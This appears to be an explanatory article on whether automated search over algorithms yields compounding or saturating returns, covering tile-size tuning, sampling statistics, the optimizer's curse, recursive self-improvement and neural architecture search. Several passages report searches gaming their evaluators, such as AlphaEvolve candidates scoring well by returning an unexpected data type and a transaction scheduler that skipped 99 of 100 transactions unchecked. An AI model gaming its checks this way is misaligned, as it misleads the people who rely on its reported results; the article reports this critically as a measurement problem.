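# Compounding or saturating returns in automated search over algorithms

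## What it means to search automatically for an algorithm

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning an input into an output, such as long division. Most tasks can be done by many algorithms, which differ in speed, memory use or accuracy. A person can look for a better one by changing a step, running the new version and keeping it if it does better. In automated search over algorithms, a computer program carries out this cycle of changing and testing. Since the 1970s, researchers have built such programs to search for theorems, faster machine code, neural network designs and, more recently, whole programs in ordinary programming languages.

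An automated search that runs ten times as long may find an algorithm that is much better, slightly better or no better, and what it finds may or may not help the next search. People disagree about which outcomes to expect, more sharply now that AI systems help design AI systems.

### A search with six candidates

Multiplying two square tables of numbers, called matrices, is a convenient example. For each entry of the result, the computer takes a row of the first matrix and a column of the second, multiplies them pairwise and adds up the products. Leiserson (2018) used 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, the opening lecture of an MIT course on fast software. Multiplying them this way takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications.

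A simple program for matrix multiplication has three nested loops, which a programmer can order in six ways without changing the answer. In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, a later version of the same lecture, Chen (2025) reports that the fastest order took 178 seconds and the slowest 3,057. The difference comes from the cache, a small, fast memory next to the processor that holds recently used data. A bad loop order makes the processor fetch data from the slower main memory more often.

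Tiling serves the same purpose. The program computes the result in square blocks, or tiles, instead of row by row. One row of the result holds 4,096 entries and costs 16,785,408 memory accesses by Leiserson's count, because the program has to read the whole second matrix to fill it. A tile of 64 by 64 also holds 4,096 entries, and it costs 528,384 accesses, about one thirty-second as many. Small tiles reuse little data and large ones overflow the cache, so the best size lies somewhere in between, at a point that depends on the details of the machine. Leiserson's method for finding it is to experiment. By this stage the program also had the compiler's optimizations and ran on all 18 cores of the machine, so the times are in seconds rather than minutes:

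| Side of the tile | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 6.74 |
| 8 | 2.76 |
| 16 | 2.49 |
| 32 | 1.74 |
| 64 | 2.33 |
| 128 | 2.13 |

Of these six sizes, 32 is the best on this machine. The search took six runs and about eighteen seconds of running time.

### The parts of a search

Larger searches have the same parts as this one. The search space is the set of candidate algorithms that a search can propose. Here it is six programs that differ in one number. Later in the lecture, Leiserson timed a different program, which splits each matrix into quarters, then splits the quarters, and so on until the pieces are small. It finished in 1.30 seconds. The search above could not have found this program however long it ran, because no choice of tile size turns the tiled program into it.

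The proposer produces candidates. For the tiles, it is a list of numbers read from top to bottom. In other searches, the proposer makes random changes, called mutations, to the best candidates so far, or it is a language model that writes new code. The evaluator gives each candidate a score, and in this case it is a stopwatch. The search strategy is the rule for choosing which candidates to try next based on earlier scores.

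A search that can try every candidate needs no strategy, but ten settings with six values each already make about sixty million combinations. *tritonBLAS* (2025), a paper on choosing tile sizes by analysis instead of trial, gives the work of exhaustive search as P × M × N × K for P tilings, where M, N and K are the matrix dimensions, because every trial carries out the full multiplication. A strategy therefore has to skip most candidates, and it may skip good ones. Suppose a search starts with a tile size of 128, halves it each time and stops as soon as the program gets slower. It would time 128 at 2.13 seconds and 64 at 2.33, then stop and choose 128. The same rule, starting at 4 and doubling each time, ends at 32.

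*Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) has a compact formal statement of the task:

$$x^* \in \arg\max_{x \in X} E(x; C)$$

Here C is the task, X is the set of possible programs for it, E is the evaluator, and x* is a program with the highest score in X. The problem comes with no formula for E, so the search can get scores only by running it. When the proposer is a language model, according to the paper, the search covers only the subset of X that the model has learned to treat as plausible. A valid program that the model would never write is effectively outside the search space.

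Strategy and proposer usually work in a loop. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one for research on computer systems such as databases and networks. A prompt generator combines the problem statement with some earlier solutions, a language model writes a new solution, and an evaluator runs it on a fixed workload and scores it. A store keeps every solution with its score, and a selector picks which ones go into the next prompt. The loop ends when a solution is good enough, the money runs out or a researcher stops it.

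People choose the search space and the evaluator. One example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that keeps a population of programs and uses a language model to modify them (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). Its user must supply a plain-language problem statement, a typically naive starting program, and an evaluation function that the system cannot change (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026). The user can also restrict what may vary. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a paper on singular points in algebraic geometry, the mathematicians allowed changes to only one marked region of the code.

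This division of labor leaves much of the work to humans. Cheng and colleagues surveyed 31 doctoral students in computer systems, who spent 21.5% of their research time on designing algorithms and 20.1% on evaluating them. The loop takes over those two stages, but humans still decide what to work on, build the test environment and write up the results.

An evaluator rewards what it measures, which may differ from what its author meant. Bäuerle and colleagues saw candidate programs in AlphaEvolve that got undeserved high scores by returning an unexpected type of data. The mathematicians working on singular points had to watch for apparently perfect scores that came from a weak set of test cases. Timings can also vary slightly between runs. Leiserson's summary slide lists the tiled program at 1.79 seconds, presumably the 1.74-second setting timed again.

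### Some terms from machine learning

Many of these searches look for machine learning systems, use them to propose candidates, or both. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, arranged in layers. Its architecture specifies the number and kind of layers and the connections between them. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to bring the network's outputs on example data closer to the desired ones. The loss is a number that measures how far off the outputs still are. Hyperparameters are settings that someone must choose before training starts, such as the size of the steps.

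A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It writes text, including computer code, by predicting one token after another. Companies charge for language models by the token, so the number of tokens used is a natural measure of how much a search has cost. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, running a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next.

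A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. If a program tries ten thousand candidates on the same tasks and keeps the best, part of the winner's score may come from quirks of those tasks. A held-out test addresses this by evaluating the winner on data or tasks that played no part in choosing it. In machine learning this usually means three separate sets of data: a training set, a validation set for choosing among candidates, and a test set that is not used until the choice is final.

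### Five fields that search

Neural architecture search looks for the architecture of a neural network. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, defined the goal as finding, within a fixed budget, the architecture with the highest accuracy on validation data after training. As a formula:

$$\min_{a \in A} L_{val}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w L_{train}(w, a)$$

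The right-hand part is ordinary training, which finds the weights w that minimize the training loss for a given architecture a. The left-hand part compares the trained networks by their validation loss. Fully scoring one candidate therefore means training a whole network, and much of the field's ingenuity has gone into estimates that need less computation. White and colleagues divide a search into three parts and treat the proposer as part of the strategy. This works well enough when candidates are assembled from a list of permitted building blocks, but less well when a language model writes them, because one then wants to know how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the rule that steered it.

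Automated machine learning (AutoML) extends the search to everything a data scientist does: cleaning the data, choosing the inputs, picking a type of model and setting the hyperparameters. Dong, Kedziora and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Deep Learning*, summed it up as the idea that no part of the workflow should necessarily depend on a human. The usual score is again the finished model's accuracy on data it did not train on.

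Compiler autotuning searches for compiler settings that make a given program run faster. A compiler translates code into machine instructions, and it has many switches whose effects are hard to predict. Leiserson's matrix program, for example, ran in 54.63 seconds at the compiler's second optimization level and 55.58 seconds at the third, which is supposedly stronger. Autotuners run the program and time it, as in the search for a tile size, though some minimize its length or energy use instead.

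Program synthesis is the search for a program that meets a specification, which can be a handful of input and output examples, a logical formula or a sentence in English. Programs are judged by the share of examples or tests they pass, or by a proof that they meet the specification, often with a preference for shorter programs. *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design* (2026) describes both program synthesis and evolutionary code search as a language model proposing programs and an automatic evaluator providing feedback.

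Automated theorem discovery looks for mathematical statements that are both true and worth knowing. A proof checker, which goes through a formal proof line by line and accepts or rejects it, is an excellent evaluator of truth. There is no such evaluator of worth, so programs have had to rely on rules of thumb, such as how general a statement is or how often it helps to prove others.

### Why people expect the gains to grow, or to stop

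The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the classic reason to expect that gains will grow. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, and he called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make." Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

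The argument does not specify how large each improvement is. Each machine may improve on its predecessor by less than the one before did, so that the series approaches a limit instead of exploding. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made the central open question how much further improvement results from putting an improvement back into the work. He defended the explosive answer but also set out the opposing case, which he called the "intelligence fizzle". On this view, most search spaces are enormous and the easy finds go first, so an amount of work w might yield a return of only log(w). Adding that return to the next round's work gives log(w + log(w)). With natural logarithms and w = 1,000, reinvestment barely raises the return, from 6.908 in the first round to 6.915 in the second and 6.915 again in the third.

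The tile search is settled after six timings, and further timing can only confirm the answer. Bäuerle and colleagues report that in AlphaEvolve, most graphs of the best score rise rapidly at first and then slowly level off. Having a program work on itself does not guarantee continued improvement either. In the essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky describes an optimizing compiler that compiles its own code. The compiler gets faster once and then never improves again, because the faster version applies the same optimizations as the slow one.

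The opposing hope is that automated searches can now improve their own components. Cheng and colleagues suggest that researchers could apply their loop to AI systems themselves, producing a "compounding acceleration" of discovery. The common name for this process is recursive self-improvement. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic wrote in the summer of 2026 that nobody had achieved it yet but that it could arrive before most institutions are prepared. Good had no record of automated design to check his argument against, but there are now several decades of searches with records of both effort and score.

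## What counts as saturating and what counts as compounding

A returns curve plots the best score so far against the effort spent, which can be measured in candidates tried, hours, tokens or dollars. The curve never falls, because a search keeps its best candidate while it tries others. A single run's curve is jagged and depends a good deal on luck, so a curve of the expected best score at each budget is more informative. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) obtained this curve in *Evolution or Illusion?* by running each of three language-model searches 40 times per task and averaging the best score over all subsets of those runs.

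*EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) gave AI agents 12 hours on each of 134 tasks in science, programming and other fields. The strongest agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours. Its average then rose by 6.7, 2.4, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.4 points over the next five two-hour periods.

Returns are saturating when each further unit of effort yields less, so that the score approaches a plateau, as it does here. Returns are compounding when gains make later gains larger or easier to achieve. Because saturation describes the shape of the curve and compounding describes how earlier gains affect later ones, a search can compound to some degree and still level off. This happens if the remaining improvements get harder faster than the search gets better at finding them.

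### Why plain sampling saturates

The simplest search is independent sampling, which draws many candidates without feedback from earlier ones and keeps the best. How the best score grows depends on the distribution of candidate scores. The table shows the expected best score for four distributions.

| Candidates | Uniform (0 to 1) | Standard normal | Exponential (mean 1) | Pareto (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
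| 10 | 0.909 | 1.54 | 2.93 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 2.51 | 5.19 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 3.24 | 7.49 | 56.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 3.85 | 9.79 | 177 |

If candidates' scores follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, going from 10 candidates to 100 takes 90 more draws and raises the expected best score by 0.97. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 takes 9,000 more draws and raises it by 0.61, and an expected best of 5 takes about two million draws. The expected best has no ceiling, but its curve soon looks flat. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) gives its leading term as σ√(2 ln n) for n draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For 1,000 draws with σ = 1, this is 3.72, somewhat above the true 3.24, and smaller correction terms account for most of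 the difference.

The other columns follow from a theorem in Jones (2022), *Recipes and Economic Growth*, which models new ideas as draws from a distribution. Let F̄(x) be the probability that a candidate scores above x, and let Z be the best score among K candidates. As K grows, K·F̄(Z) converges to a random quantity with mean 1, so after K draws the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/K for any continuous distribution. Records therefore become rare at the same rate for all these distributions, but how much each record adds depends on the distribution. With a bounded distribution, such as the uniform, the gains shrink as the best score approaches the upper bound. With an exponential tail, the best score grows as ln K. With a Pareto distribution, it grows as K^(1/β), because the tail F̄(x) = x^(−β) is heavy, meaning that extremely good candidates are rare but not vanishingly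 so.

With β = 2, every tenfold increase in effort roughly triples the best score, with no sign of a plateau, although the average gain per extra candidate falls about tenfold from the top of that column to the bottom. Heavy tails make the gains from sampling much larger, but they do not make the next improvement easier to find.

### Stacking, reuse and recursion

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent experiment for two days on the code that trains a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that together they sped up training of a somewhat larger model by 11%, or about half a percent each if they contributed equally. This is stacking, in which separate improvements to the same algorithm add up or multiply. Stacked gains can look like compound interest, since two gains of 10% make 21%, but they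 count as compounding only if earlier gains make later ones easier to find. In this case, the last ten changes would have to have been harder to find without the first ten.

Returns can compound through reuse, in which an earlier discovery becomes a building block that makes later ones easier to find. *EdgeBench* gave the same model 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run that kept its files and feedback or as six separate two-hour attempts that each started from nothing. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the best of the six attempts scored 36.1, so keeping accumulated work added 6.9 points for the same total time. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated refinement of the best solution with independent sampling, using scores on which 1 matches the best published result. With 128 calls to a small language model, refinement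 gained up to 0.102 on a task of arranging 16 points, but its advantage shrank to 0.016 once that task saturated.

Jones's model shows how much reuse could matter. If an idea is a combination of ingredients, 20 ingredients allow about a million combinations, and a twenty-first doubles the number. When the number of draws grows this fast, even a thin-tailed distribution can produce exponential growth. But somebody has to evaluate the combinations, and in the model the number of ingredients processed grows because the number of researchers does. A larger stock of candidates creates an opportunity for reuse, but returns compound only if the stock also makes good candidates easier to find.

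Recursion occurs when a discovery improves the searcher itself, so that the next round of search is more productive. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a usable criterion: each system in a sequence must help to build the next, and each new one must need less work than its predecessor for a similar gain, or get a larger gain from the same resources. Karpathy's experiment does not meet this criterion because, as Kahn points out, the agent tuned a different and much smaller model. The 20 changes did not make the agent better at finding further changes.

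### A fixed multiple per round

How strong does the link between gains have to be? Divide the effort into rounds of equal cost, and let each round's percentage gain be a fixed multiple of the gain before. If the first gain is 10% and the multiple is 0.5, the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. Starting from a level of 1, the totals are:

| Multiple | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | In the long run |
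|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.206 | 1.213 | 1.214 | stops at 1.214 |
| 0.9 | 1.48 | 1.88 | 2.35 | stops at 2.65 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 2.59 | 6.73 | steady exponential growth |
| 1.1 | 1.78 | 4.36 | 134 | accelerating growth |

Any fixed multiple below 1 leads to a plateau, because the gains form a geometric series with a finite sum. A multiple of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, and a higher multiple gives acceleration. The rows are hard to tell apart early on. After five rounds, a search that will plateau at 2.65 has reached 1.48, and one that will accelerate without limit has reached 1.78, a difference that noise could easily hide. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) cautions that a few generations of gains in a system's ability to improve do not imply sustained acceleration.

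Yudkowsky illustrated the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, where k was the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. While k was below 1, each withdrawal of the control rod made the number of neutrons rise and then level off. At k = 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut the reactor down. Doubling took that long only because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that arrive with a delay. Without them, the same k would have meant doubling every tenth of a second. Growth therefore continues only if the multiple is above 1, at a speed that depends on how long each round takes.

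Economists state the condition in continuous time. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider the percentage by which the pace of discovery rises when the level of technology rises by 1% and outside inputs, such as human labor and computing power, stay fixed. If that percentage is above 1%, growth accelerates by itself; if it is exactly 1%, growth is exponential; if it is below 1%, the growth rate falls. A related measure, the returns to research effort r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The growth rate can fall without progress reaching a plateau. For example, an algorithm that gains the same absolute amount every round may improve by 10%, then 9.1%, then 8.3%, and never stop improving. In this case, the multiple is always below 1 but gradually approaches it.

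The multiple can also cross the threshold as progress continues. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder. In the paper's reference case, that rate is 2/(1 − x), where x is the share of the available progress already made. A constant feedback strength of 5 would give a ratio of 2.5 at the start, 1.25 at the halfway point and 0.5 at 80%, so the amplification would be temporary.

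### Cases that are hard to classify

A score can grow exponentially despite diminishing returns if search effort grows fast enough. If the number of draws from the Pareto distribution above doubles every year, the score grows by a steady 41% a year. If the number of draws is instead the same each year from the start, growth falls to about 5% in the eleventh year and 0.5% in the hundred-and-first. Much of economic history seems to resemble the first case. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from industries ranging from agriculture to semiconductors that stable growth has required ever more research.

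A smooth curve can also hide a series of plateaus. In one *EdgeBench* task, an agent had to reconstruct a published gravitational-wave signal. It submitted 224 attempts, of which 27 raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point, and the score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 in uneven jumps. Averaged over all 134 tasks, however, the curves are so regular that a fit to the first six and a half hours predicts the rest of the 12 hours to within a point. This smoothness comes from averaging and doesn't show that progress on one task helped with another, since the runs were separate. Similarly, when people open a new search space each time the old one is exhausted, returns compound only if work in the old space made the new one easier to reach.

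A single large jump is harder to judge. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), a compact program for training small language models, has a public leaderboard for the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Between January and March 2026 the record fell from 3.04 hours to 2.91, 2.76 and then 2.02. These are speed-ups of 4.5%, 5.4% and 37%, so naively dividing the last gain by the one before gives a multiple near 7. But the 37% gain came from switching to Nvidia's ClimbMix dataset, and the leaderboard gives no evidence that the earlier changes to number formats and batch size made that switch easier to find, so it counts as one large draw. Several more gains of that size from the same resources would make the case for compounding much stronger.

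A score with a maximum can also level off because of the test rather than the search. A classifier that goes from 90% correct to 95% and then to 97.5% gains half as much the second time, and it can gain at most another 2.5 points however well the search works. A harder test would help show whether the search itself has slowed, and plotting the same results differently might too.

### The choice of axis

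That classifier's remaining error halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. Xing and colleagues fit their results in this way, using the logarithm of the gap to the best published score. When one model packs 26 circles into a square by refining one solution at a time, each doubling of the number of steps removes about a third of the gap, which looks like constant progress when plotted this way. The same fitted curve looks like a plateau in raw scores, which are 0.72, 0.82, 0.88 and 0.92 at 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps.

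Switching between raw and logarithmic scores has a similar effect. An algorithm that improves by 10% every round has a multiple of 1 in percentage terms. Starting from a score of 1, its absolute gains are 0.1, then 0.11, then 0.121, which is a multiple of 1.1. The same results form a straight line on a logarithmic scale and an upward curve on an ordinary one, so a writer can accurately call them either steady or accelerating.

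Measuring cost instead of score makes the largest difference. GPT-2 scored 0.2565 on a standard set of language tests, and seven years later the fastest *nanochat* entry scores almost the same, 0.2571. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and matching it now costs about $48. In January 2026, when the cost was still $73, Karpathy put the decline at 600-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year, in a note reproduced by Willison (2026). Cheaper computing accounts for part of the decline, and an average rate between two dates cannot show whether the yearly gains were growing or shrinking.

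The choice of effort axis also matters. When Xing and colleagues counted calls to the model, larger models were ahead. When they counted computation, three model sizes had nearly the same curve on the point-arranging task. None of these plots is wrong, but to test whether one gain makes the next easier, the sensible axis is the quantity the next round uses, such as the cost of an experiment. It is best to choose that axis before looking at the results.

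### The optimizer's curse

A returns curve can rise even when nothing improves. Suppose that 700 candidates are equally good and the evaluator adds a random error to each score. The winner is the candidate with the luckiest error, and if the errors are normally distributed, the largest of 700 errors is 3.1 standard deviations on average. If measured training times have a standard deviation of half a percent, the winner will look about 1.6% faster than it is. This false gain grows as candidates are added, following the normal column of the sampling table.

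Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. A short proof in Ben-Haim (2019), *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, shows that it requires neither normally distributed errors nor equally good candidates. Suppose each score is right on average. Let A be the candidate with the highest score and B the one that is truly best. A's score is at least as high as B's, and its true quality is no higher, so A's score overstates its quality by at least as much as B's does. B's overstatement averages zero because noise played no part in choosing B, so A's averages zero or more.

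The winner's score is most inflated when the candidates are equally good. With three such candidates, it is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If their true qualities lie one standard deviation apart, the average falls to 0.54, according to a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), who first published 0.22. Errors that all candidates share, such as a slow machine that delays every run equally, do less harm because they don't change the ranking.

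Noise also produces apparent discoveries. By the 1/K rule, scoring one unchanged program 700 times would set a new record about seven times, counting the first score. Karpathy's agent kept 20 changes, and their 11% speed-up on a larger model is better evidence than any score from the search, because that model was not used to choose them. The changes were tested together, so some of the 20 may still be worthless.

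With a flawed evaluator, more search can do actual damage. Yano and colleagues consider a case in which correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. A small sample usually has a correct answer on top. In a large one the extremes decide, and those belong to the wrong answers. They estimate the crossover at

$$n^* = e^{d^2/(2s^2)}$$

where d is the lead of the correct answers in mean score, and s is the amount by which the standard deviation of the wrong answers' scores exceeds that of the correct ones. With a lead of 1 in the mean and a difference of 0.3 in the spread, the crossover comes at about 260 candidates. Oved and colleagues ran into a blunt example. In a task of scheduling database transactions, one search found a program that scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. It scheduled one transaction out of 100 and skipped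 the rest, which the evaluator failed to check. Two of the 40 runs had found the trick, so a researcher who ran the search once would probably have missed it.

### What would establish compounding

The basic evidence for compounding is that gains at a fixed budget do not shrink from one round to the next. *EdgeBench* comes fairly close to showing this. On 18 tasks where models made similar first attempts, the improvement within two hours grew about eightfold between models released in September 2025 and those released in April 2026. The search budget was fixed, but the measurement left out the budget for building the models. If each generation took much more money and labor than the last, the result is another case of steady exponential growth sustained by growing effort.

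Each gain also has to persist on held-out data, and preferably on a different task. An improvement that disappears on fresh data was an artifact of picking the best of many noisy scores (the optimizer's curse), and one that works only on the original benchmark cannot help later searches much.

To demonstrate recursion, an improved searcher has to beat its predecessor at searching, with the same evaluator and the same resources. The comparison should cover more than one budget, because the ranking can change with the budget. On a task of planning data broadcasts at low cost, Oved and colleagues found that a search called EvoX came last of three when each had a single run and first when each had 40. The improved searcher then has to produce a successor that beats it, since one successful step could be a one-off gain. *What Improves, Who Drives It* recommends tracking the time and resources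 each generation takes along with its gains, because a larger improvement in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next.

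## The search space as a ceiling: neural architecture search

The ceiling of a search is the best score that any candidate in its search space can reach. Headroom is the gap between the current best algorithm's score and that ceiling. More search effort can use up headroom, but adding to it requires changing the space. Neural architecture search shows how much the space matters. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers tried very different strategies in similar spaces, using anywhere from half a day on one graphics processor (GPU) to more than 3,000 GPU-days.

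### A network that designs networks

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016), a paper from Google, started the modern field. Its proposer, called the controller, is a small recurrent network, which produces a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. The sequence describes an image classifier by specifying, for each layer, the height, width and number of filters (small grids of weights that slide across the image) and which earlier layers to connect. The system then builds this "child" network and trains it for 50 passes over 45,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The child's accuracy on 5,000 other pictures determines the controller's reward.

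The controller learns from these rewards by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a score. After a batch of m children, its weights θ move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log P(a_t \mid a_{1:t-1};\theta)\,(R_k-b)$$

Here a_t is the t-th choice, R_k is the reward of child k, and b is a running average of earlier results. Every choice that produced child k becomes more likely if R_k − b is positive, meaning the child did better than average, and less likely if it is negative.

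The controller designed 12,800 networks, which were trained 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. After some tuning and enlargement by hand, the best network had a test error of 3.65%. The most similar human design, a DenseNet, had 3.74%, and a different DenseNet had 3.46%, so the search had roughly matched human designs. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) say in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* that the search took 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days, although White and colleagues give two weeks.

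### Searching for a cell

To reduce this cost, Zoph and colleagues searched for a small building block, called a cell, and fixed the rest of the network by hand. The network is a stack of identical "normal" cells with an occasional "reduction" cell that halves the image size. Each cell has five blocks. For each block, the controller picks two inputs, one of 13 operations for each input, and one of two ways to combine the results. This allows about 5 × 10³⁶ sequences of choices for the two cells, many of them equivalent. The researchers chose the 13 operations from those common in the literature on image networks.

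The search took 500 GPUs four days. Its best cell, NASNet-A, also worked on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. A network of stacked NASNet-A cells classified 82.7% of the test images correctly, 1.2 points more than the best published network designed by humans, and needed 28% less computation than the previous best model.

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) kept this search space and replaced the controller with evolution. The program maintains a population of 100 trained networks. In each cycle it draws 25 at random, copies the most accurate, changes one connection or operation in the copy, trains it, and removes the oldest network. Because even good networks are eventually removed, a design that scored well by luck persists only if its descendants also score well. Each run trained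 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs in about a week.

The winner, AmoebaNet-A, reached 82.8% accuracy on ImageNet. The new search strategy had gained 0.1 points over NASNet-A, a network of comparable size from the same search space. Real and colleagues then added filters to AmoebaNet-A until the network reached the memory limit, which raised accuracy by another 1.1 points, to 83.9%.

All these searches trained each candidate from scratch. ENAS, published in 2018, uses weight sharing instead. The survey *AutoML* (2019) describes every candidate as part of one large network, so training one candidate also adjusts weights that others use. The search can then score a new candidate without training it. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) estimated that evaluating a candidate on CIFAR-10 takes an average of four GPU-hours with full training, 19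 minutes with partial training and 0.8 minutes with shared weights.

DARTS, from the same period, goes further and drops the separate proposer. At each connection, the large network computes all the permitted operations and takes a weighted average of their outputs. Gradient descent trains these mixing weights as well as the network's ordinary weights. At the end, DARTS keeps the operation with the largest mixing weight at each connection.

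| System | Strategy | Error on CIFAR-10 (%) | Search cost (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | Controller, whole network | 3.65 | 22,400 |
| NASNet-A | Controller, cells | 2.65 | 2,000 |
| AmoebaNet-B | Evolution, cells | 2.55 | 3,150 |
| ENAS | Controller, shared weights | 2.89 | 0.5 |
| DARTS | Gradient descent | 2.76 | 5 |
| Shake-Shake | Human design | 2.56 | none |

From NASNet to ENAS, the compute used for the search fell 4,000-fold, while the error rose by about a quarter of a percentage point. Li and Talwalkar caution that the methods with low reported compute actually use more, because they need several attempts to find a good cell. The human design in the last row is as accurate as the best searched one but has about nine times as many weights, so the search did find more efficient designs.

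Most of the drop from 3.65% to 2.65% came from cutout, a training trick that blanks out a random square of each picture, rather than from search. Every row except the first used cutout. Without it, NASNet-A had an error of 3.41%, so cutout accounts for 0.76 points of the improvement and the new cell for 0.24, though the new network is also less than a tenth the size of the old one.

### Random search in the same space

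Zoph and Le found that their controller clearly beat random search on a language task. In the cell space, Zoph and colleagues found random search only slightly worse than the controller and took this as a sign that the space was well constructed. Real and colleagues ran evolution, the controller and random search five times each. Evolution was ahead early on, but it and the controller finished at similar accuracy, and both beat random search.

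Later papers had weaker baselines. According to Li and Talwalkar, ENAS used a single random architecture for comparison, and DARTS used 8 on one task and 24 on the other. Li and Talwalkar gave random search the same ways of saving computation as its rivals. Their first version, ASHA, trains many random candidates briefly, gives the best quarter four times as much training, and repeats. It tried more than 700 candidates in nine GPU-days, and the one it selected had an average error of 3.03%. The second version trains shared weights on randomly chosen candidates, uses them to score thousands more, and retrains the most promising from scratch. Its error was 2.85% in the main run and 2.92% on average over six runs. When Li and Talwalkar ran DARTS themselves, with a similar amount of computation, its error was 2.78%. DARTS was still the best of the three, but its lead over the second version was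 not much larger than the variation between two trainings of the same network, about 0.1 percentage points.

The other standard test was the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text. Models are scored on perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave a model as uncertain as it is, so lower is better. Random search with shared weights reached 55.5 and DARTS 55.7, but a second run of the random search gave 56.5. Li and Talwalkar adjusted the random search's settings until it caught up with DARTS, which favors it somewhat. ASHA reached 56.4 with almost no adjustment.

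Human-designed recurrent cells did just as well as those found by search. In 2016, Zoph and Le's search found a cell that lowered the best perplexity by 3.6 points, to 62.4. By 2019, the LSTM, a human design from 1997, had reached 56.3 with better training and tuning. With a different output layer, it reached 54.4, better than any searched cell in Li and Talwalkar's comparison.

Two other studies from 2019 found the same pattern. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci tested eight search methods on five image datasets and measured each by its improvement over the average random architecture from its own space. Many methods barely beat that average, and training tricks affected the final accuracy more than the choice of cell did. Yu and colleagues compared the search phase of several methods with random selection and found that the two performed about equally well on average. They also found that rankings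 based on shared weights did not reflect the candidates' true performance.

Tables of finished results allowed a more thorough comparison. For NAS-Bench-101, researchers at Google trained all of the roughly 423,000 architectures in a small cell space, so that anyone could test a search strategy by looking up scores. White, Nolen and Savani used such tables to test local search, which moves to a better neighboring architecture until there is none. Local search was a strong baseline, and when most of the noise was removed from the scores, it beat many of the more elaborate methods.

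### Why good spaces make strategies look alike

These results follow from how little the candidates differ. Suppose the true error rates of the architectures in a space are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If the scores are exact, the best of 1,000 random candidates is 3.24 standard deviations better than average, a gain of 0.65 points. The best of 10,000 gains 0.77. With noisy scores, the expected true gain is

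$$g = m_n \cdot \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

where m_n is the expected best of n standard normal draws, s is the spread in true quality and e is the standard deviation of the noise. With a noise of 0.4 points, the gain from 1,000 candidates falls to 0.29. A smarter strategy may need fewer candidates, but there is little for it to find. In this example, cutout's 0.76 points are worth about as much as a perfect choice among 10,000 architectures.

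The noise can easily be larger than the differences between architectures. Li and Talwalkar retrained the winning cell from each of four DARTS runs. The cell that led after 100 passes over the data, with an error of 7.51%, was last after 600 passes, with 3.05%. The cell that had been third finished first, with 2.77%.

The search strategy matters more in a space with many bad candidates, which may be why Zoph and Le's controller beat random search so clearly. The cell spaces excluded most bad networks by permitting only operations that already worked well. This made average results good and reduced the compute that searches needed, but it also excluded most designs that nobody had thought of. A larger space does not necessarily have a higher ceiling, however. When Zoph and Le added two more mathematical functions to the search space for their language task, the search did about as well as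 before.

### Which searched architectures people used

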